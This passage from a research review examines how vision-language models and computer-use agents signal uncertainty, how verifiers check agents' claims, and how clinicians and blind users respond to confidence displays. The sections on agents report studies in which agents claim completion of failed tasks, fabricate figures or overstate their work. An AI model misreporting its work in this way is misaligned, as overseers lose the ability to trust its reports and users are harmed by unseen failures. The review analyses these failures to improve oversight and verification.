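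Models also rarely warn about these conflicts. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3.5, the best of several older models, detected 35.0% of mismatches between clinical text and images. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, found that four models did not flag contradictions between a retrieved report and a chest X-ray, although a probe could tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. Strengthening the internal signal found by the probe never made the models report a contradiction, and the models attended less to the image when the pair was mismatched. The researchers conclude that the models are uncertain rather than hiding a conflict they have detected.

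The closest experiments that measured confidence changed or removed the scan instead of the clinical text. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), MedGemma's confidence in its chosen answer rose from 57 to 95 when the mammogram was blanked out or removed. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that four systems repeated about half of their correct answers after the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label, even though the swap made those answers wrong. The systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the image than when it did not.

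### When an agent's expectation contradicts the screen

An agent that operates a computer receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, and then receives another screenshot. It usually also keeps a written record of its actions. Suppose it clicks "Save" and records that it has saved the file, but the next screenshot shows an error message. The image now conflicts with false text that the agent wrote itself. The agent has also learned to expect that clicking "Save" normally saves a file, which supports the false text.

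Agents that control robots have the same problem. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code and Codex claimed completion in 82% and 71% of their failed runs. A check using only the final camera frames that the agents had already received detected 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. In most cases, then, the agent claimed completion despite having received evidence that it had failed.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) treats an agent's declaration that a task is complete as a kind of confidence. The researchers altered websites to make tasks harder. Three agents that worked only from the screen declared 38 to 51% of these runs complete, but 65 to 94% of the runs they declared complete had failed. If "complete" is taken to mean 100% confidence, the agents were overconfident by 65 to 94 percentage points on those runs. These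 rates apply to deliberately difficult tasks. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order's status.

### Contradicted and fabricated claims

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the Universal Verifier, which they built to compare an agent's claims with its screenshots. They call a claim a contradiction if a screenshot shows otherwise, as when an agent reports that a business has no booking system although a booking calendar was on the screen. They call it a fabrication if nothing supports it, as when an agent reports a price that appears in no screenshot.

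The distinction between contradicted and fabricated claims resembles the one between conflict and ignorance in Dempster-Shafer theory, and it affects how hard a claim is to check. An overseer can refute a contradicted claim with one screenshot, but has to search all of them to establish that a claim is fabricated. Contradictions can still be easy to miss. In one run, an agent reported a model's improvement on an image-captioning test as 6.2%, when the figure on the page it had opened was 2.8%.

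A lack of evidence doesn't always make a claim wrong. If an agent has viewed all the relevant pages and found no way to book online, the checker accepts its report that online booking isn't available. But the checker rejects an answer about the best team in a hockey conference if the agent looked at only one of the two divisions.

The Universal Verifier writes its scoring criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run with and without those screenshots. If the two scores differ, the agent may have made a plausible claim that the screen doesn't support. On three web benchmarks, the verifier counted 0.40 to 0.50 contradictions or fabrications per run for GPT-5, and 0.82 to 1.08 for the smaller Fara-7B.

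### Whether automated checkers agree with people

Rosset and colleagues compared their checker with two older checkers on 140 runs labelled by their own staff and 106 labelled by annotators from the company Browserbase. A false acceptance is a failed run that the checker marks as successful.

| Checker | Model it uses | False acceptances, staff labels | Successes rejected, staff labels | False acceptances, Browserbase | Successes rejected, Browserbase |
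|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Giving the older checkers a newer model reduced false acceptances but made them reject more successful runs. The Universal Verifier had the fewest false acceptances on both sets, but it rejected almost a third of the successful runs. The 1% figure is probably too optimistic, because the verifier's designers used those 140 runs to develop it.

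Rosset and colleagues conclude that their checker agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but this holds only for labels the Browserbase annotators gave after reading the checker's verdict. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Before the annotators saw the verdict, kappa was 0.39 between the checker and people and 0.57 between two people. Afterwards, the first figure rose to 0.63 and the second fell to 0.53.

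Annotators changed 34 judgments of success or failure, 31 of them from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the checker, but one annotator's examples suggest real corrections and show that people can also rely on expectations when evidence is missing. This annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at UPS pickup points because they sounded like normal UPS services, then found that no screenshot showed them.

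### When the screen is not enough

A checker that reads only screenshots can't confirm changes that don't appear in them. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that can also read files, databases and settings after an agent has finished. It treats the agent's completion message as a claim to test, and the message alone can never satisfy a requirement. The checker abstains when the evidence is inconclusive. The table compares its false acceptances in three test environments with those of a VLM that judged the final screenshot and a script that another model wrote for each task.

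| Environment | Final-screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of agents' false claims of completion. The table counts abstentions as rejections, which favours the only checker that could abstain. However, the desktop figure may overstate VeriCUA's errors. The benchmark's program supplied the labels treated as correct, and about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false acceptances were runs that this program had wrongly marked as failures. Without those runs, the desktop figure would be between 5 and 6%.

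VeriCUA decided 82% of the phone runs when it could inspect both the screen and stored data, but only 45% with the screen alone. It made three false acceptances either way. One task was to record a single video, but the agent recorded three. Both other checkers passed the run, even though the phone's media storage contained the extra clips.

VeriCUA's advantage was smaller on recorded runs, where no checker can inspect the computer. It agreed with human labels on 87.2% of 1,019 runs, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash, and 89.7% for a single call to Claude Opus 4.8. VeriCUA's extra searching helped mainly on the 284 hardest runs, where it scored 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for the single Gemini call. In one recording, two of three other judges accepted an agent's answer for the nearest park, although a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer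 one.

*Coati* (2026), a phone agent with a built-in check, shows how the final screen can mislead. Asked to hide every listing marked as sold, the agent hid one of six and claimed to be finished. The other five were further down the page, so a check of the final screen accepted the claim. The developers fixed this by giving the checker a record of whether the agent had reached the end of the list. In tests, the share of false completions was 8.0% without checking and 5.4% with it, but with only 9 and 16 false completions, the difference could easily be chance.

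### Evidence from use

The medical and computer-use results so far come from benchmarks and staged tests. Restrepo and colleagues used real X-rays and clinical text but created the mismatches themselves, so their results don't show how often a model in a hospital receives the wrong patient's notes. Byun and colleagues write that their findings still need validation in clinical settings.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified ordinary users' reports of agent failures, including posts on Reddit. In 679 reports (10.3%), an agent had misrepresented what it had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. These reports confirm that false completion claims occur outside benchmarks, but they can't show how common the claims are, because people seldom post about tasks that went well and can't report false claims they never noticed.

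Many such reports concern agents that work with files and code instead of screenshots. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it identified in this kind of work overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all of them, but the page still requested only 100. To estimate how often this happens in deployed screenshot-based agents, a provider could check a random sample of tasks reported as complete against the final state of the computer.

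## What people do with a model's confidence

A signal of doubt is useful only if it changes which answers an overseer accepts. Researchers have tested such signals on blind users, paid online participants and clinicians. Some experiments used images and others only text, and few used a VLM's own confidence.

### Users who cannot see the image

Many blind and low-vision people use VLMs to read food labels or identify products at home, and they can't compare the answer with the picture. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 of these users and tested four VLMs on 1,859 photographs blind people had taken of household products. GPT-4.1, the best of the four, identified 98% of the products in good photographs but only 75% in photographs with faults such as blur, rotation or bad framing. Many respondents had trouble taking a good photograph, and most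 apps offer little that would help them notice errors, such as a confidence score or alternative descriptions.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built software that collected nine descriptions of each image, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and presented them in three styles. A list gave all nine in full. A merged description kept the alternatives in one text, for example by describing a table with a marble, glass or wood top, and could also give the number of descriptions supporting each alternative. A summary sorted the claims into agreements, disagreements and details that only some models mentioned.

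Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried the software on nine images. The researchers chose difficult cases, including charts, badly taken photographs and questions of taste. Each person received a single description for three images, the list for three, and the merged description with the summary for three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed wrong, speculative or subjective, and then rated how reliable the text seemed from 1 to 7.

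| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct flags for wrong or speculative claims, total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Mistaken flags, total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged description and summary as with a single description. Some increase is expected because nine descriptions contain more claims than one and probably more errors. The proportion of correct flags is more informative, and it was 78% with a single description and 88% with the merged version, excluding opinions and irrelevant comments. But single descriptions received only 23 such flags, so the difference could easily be chance.

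Participants rated each description as a whole, so the experiment can't show how far trust in correct claims fell. The mistaken flags show that people sometimes lost trust in them. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. All nine images were difficult, so the lower ratings also don't show whether people would keep trusting an accurate description of an easy picture. Some loss of trust was probably justified, because participants gave the single descriptions of these difficult images 5.78, after rating the reliability of such tools at 4.56 on average before the test.

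With a single description, people had little evidence to judge by. More than half of their flags were for missing detail. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although it was among those with the most factual errors. With several descriptions, people relied almost entirely on inconsistencies, so they would miss any error that all the models made. If all nine descriptions said a five-legged dog had four legs, the summary would list "four legs" as an agreement.

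### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests how much the placement of a warning matters. In its puzzle task, a person sees a target pattern and describes its pieces to GPT-4.1. The model receives images of 24 similar-looking pieces, places its best guess at the piece described, and replies. The person usually can't see the board, so the reply is the only evidence of which piece the model chose.

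The researchers had 210 people read recordings of these exchanges and decide whether to accept each placement. About 36% of the placements were right. Each participant saw one of five versions, so the comparisons are between groups of about 42 people.

| What participants received | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | How confident the model sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
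| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message with a description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

People who received only the original messages could not tell right placements from wrong ones. A description of the chosen piece helped even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong placements improved their judgments further, to about the level of participants who could see the board. But the researchers needed the right answers to decide where to hedge, and a working system would not have them.

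The more realistic version added a hedge when the model spread its stated probabilities widely over the pieces. Participants thought the model sounded about as unsure as it did with the ideal hedges, but they accepted more wrong placements and fewer right ones. They accepted 49% of right placements that were hedged by mistake, compared with 87% of the same placements without hedges.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges based on a weak signal can do more harm than good. In their test, the model's confidence barely distinguished right placements from wrong ones. Its error-detection AUROC on these exchanges was 0.5, and 69% of placements with hedges were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements. The experiment therefore shows that nearly random hedges make people more cautious but no better at spotting errors. Hedges appeared to do harm compared with giving descriptions alone,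 but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14 for the gap between accepting right and wrong placements). Participants also reported what they would do rather than working with the model live.

Better calibration alone wouldn't solve this problem. On a larger set of 554 placements, the model's token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.442, compared with 0.152 for its stated probabilities. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.644 and 0.648, so hedges based on the better-calibrated stated probabilities would have been no more likely to fall on the model's errors.

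Even a good confidence signal may not improve people's decisions if they struggle with the same cases as the model. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions overall. The participants also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

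### Confident wording without images

Two text-only experiments hid the model's answer to isolate the effect of its wording. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people per language. Each answered 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese. They saw only the start of each reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time on average.

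Whether that is too often depends on the model. The researchers separately measured how often strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong. GPT-4o's were wrong 11% of the time in English, so relying on two thirds of them is not reckless. Llama-3.1-8B's were wrong 70% of the time in Japanese, and people relied on strongly worded Japanese replies 79% of the time. Multiplying the two Japanese rates gives a 55% chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the user relies on it. This assumes people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. That was true in the experiment because nobody saw the answers, but in ordinary use people can notice some mistakes.

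Hedges may also lose their effect when they are common. GPT-4o used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more often than in English, which matches how people normally use the two languages. Participants relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging did not protect them.

How much people rely on a statement of confidence can also depend on how confident the speaker usually is. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents that gave the same 20 moderately confident replies. One agent also gave ten very confident replies, and the other gave ten unsure ones. People relied on the moderate replies significantly less when they came from the usually confident agent. An overseer who has seen a model report "95%" hundreds of times might therefore take "80%" as a warning, while a new user might find it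 reassuring.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice can mislead even people trained to interpret the image in front of them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

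The absence of a warning can also mislead. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer. Radiologists found 71% of the cancers in those 14 when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's results. They also searched the images slightly less when using the AI. On mammograms where the AI marked a cancer that wasn't there, however, radiologists correctly cleared the patient 39% of the time with the AI's results and 21% of the time without them.

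Some clinicians trust AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their correct diagnosis in 85.6% of the cases where the AI gave wrong advice. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its advice only 10% of the time. A signal showing when to trust the advice would help them more than another reason to doubt it.

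### Wrong advice with and without displayed confidence

In a randomized trial, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) compared wrong advice with and without displayed confidence (*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*). Thirty pharmacists decided whether the pills in photographs of filled bottles matched a reference picture, with advice from an image classifier, not a VLM. Half saw only whether features such as colour and shape matched, and the other half also saw a chart of the classifier's probabilities. Everyone also completed 100 trials without AI, using different photographs.

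| Pills and AI advice | Trials per pharmacist | Right without AI | Right with advice only | Right with advice and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pills, AI approves | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct pills, AI rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pills, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI approves | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the probabilities protected pharmacists against advice to approve the wrong pills. The last row is weak evidence for this because, with two trials for each of 15 pharmacists, the percentages represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

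In the first row, which is based on 900 decisions per group, the probabilities made performance worse. Pharmacists who saw them rejected 5.9% of the correct pills that the AI had approved, compared with 0.8% for those who didn't, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower (93.1% against 94.2%). An average US community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so if pharmacists behaved the same way at work, the probabilities would cause about 60 extra needless rejections a week. Showing the probabilities might still be worthwhile if it stopped enough dangerous errors, but the trial was too small to estimate how many it would stop.

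In a larger experiment with chest X-rays, Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, found no evidence that the AI's displayed confidence affected physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses or how useful they found the AI. The sample was 220 physicians, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*. An effect may have been hard to detect because the high and low confidence ranges were adjacent (80–94% and 65–79%, according to Healthcare in Europe), and a physician could reasonably treat 78% and 82% alike.

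A precise percentage can mislead. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents were given text-only breast-imaging cases that included an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a suitable estimate but only 45.3% with a misleading one. Advanced residents scored 90.7% and 89.3%. The early-stage residents had less confidence in the misleading estimates, with a median rating of 3 out of 5 instead of 4, but still often followed them. The percentage described the patient's risk, not the chance that the estimate was right, so it did not indicate when the estimate was wrong.

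### How many errors a limited number of checks can find

In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, 95 contain errors, and 50 of those 95 are among the 100 reports with conflicting inputs. An overseer who has time to check 100 reports, and who recognizes every error in them, would find 9.5 reports with errors on average by choosing at random and 50 by choosing the reports with conflicting inputs.

Real conflict flags miss some conflicts and raise false alarms. Let $s$ be the share of conflicting reports that receive a flag and $f$ the share of consistent reports that receive one by mistake. If flags within each group are unrelated to whether the report is right, the share of flagged reports that contain an error is

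$$\frac{50s + 45f}{100s + 900f}.$$

The table assumes that the overseer checks flagged reports first, choosing at random if there are more than 100, and uses any remaining checks on randomly chosen unflagged reports.

| Conflicting reports flagged | Consistent reports flagged | Total flags | Errors found in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | No flags | 0 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 50.0 |
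| 50% | 0% | 50 | 28.7 |
| 100% | 10% | 190 | 28.7 |
| 50% | 10% | 140 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 50% | 550 | 13.2 |

Wrongly flagging a tenth of the consistent reports does as much harm here as missing half of the conflicts, because consistent reports are nine times as common. Popordanoska and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA that reported 76.9% of conflicts and, at worst, would wrongly flag 8.8% of consistent inputs. At those rates, the overseer would find about 27 errors.

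These figures change greatly if the flags depend on whether the model was right. A false caption can alter how a model reads an image, so the model may both answer wrongly and miss the conflict. Suppose it flags only the 50 conflicting reports that it got right. The overseer finds no errors in those, and the other 50 checks find five errors among the remaining 950 reports, which is worse than checking at random. If the model instead flags only the 50 conflicting reports that it got wrong, the overseer finds about 52 errors. The model flags exactly half of the conflicts in both cases, so a detection rate alone doesn't show how useful the flags are.

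### What a useful signal of doubt must do

To improve on random checks, a signal must rank wrong reports above right ones. A perfect conflict flag does this only partly, because half of the reports it marks are right and it misses the 45 errors in consistent reports. With a perfect ranking, people would find all 95 errors in 95 checks. Studies of displayed confidence should therefore measure whether people catch more errors, not just whether they trust the model more. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians who saw the AI's uncertainty about MRI scans trusted it more (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5) and reviewed its work faster (39 against 45 seconds), but neither result shows that they spent their time on the scans that most needed review.

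A confidence signal should indicate the source of the doubt as well as rank the reports, so that the overseer knows what to do about a doubtful one. A blind user can retake a blurred photograph, and a hospital can replace a report that belongs to another patient, but looking at an ambiguous scan may not resolve the doubt. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), excluding 23 ambiguous images from a set of 50 reduced measured over-reliance on the AI from 15.6% to 11.4%.

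However, explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified pictures of blood cells with an AI that displayed uncertainty scores, and they agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining the uncertainty sometimes increased their confidence in a wrong prediction, because the explanation matched their own doubts. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a similar problem in an experiment with ten readers and 100 chest-imaging cases. Better explanations made readers more likely to accept the model's suggestions, whether right or wrong. In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong tumour diagnosis that came with a persuasive explanation.

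The descriptions in the puzzle experiment worked better, probably because they stated a fact that people could compare with their own instructions. Similarly, an overseer can check a statement like "The photo shows a blue bus, but the caption calls it red." An argument that the bus must be blue may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

Warnings must also be rare enough for the overseer to act on them. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues that medical models should offer advice selectively, because clinicians have to verify every suggestion. In the example, if the flags catch 77% of conflicts, they can mark at most about 2.6% of consistent reports before they outnumber the 100 available checks. If they mark a tenth of the consistent reports, about 74% of all flagged reports are right, and an overseer may start to ignore the flags. The evidence that overseers would do so is indirect.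 The results on Japanese hedges fit this prediction, but none of these experiments followed overseers through weeks of false alarms.

An overseer should also reserve some checks for unflagged reports, since the mammogram readers did worst when the AI had marked nothing. If the model flags only the conflicts it got right, 20 random checks of unflagged reports would find about two errors, while the flagged reports would contain none. The overseer would then have reason to stop relying on the flags.
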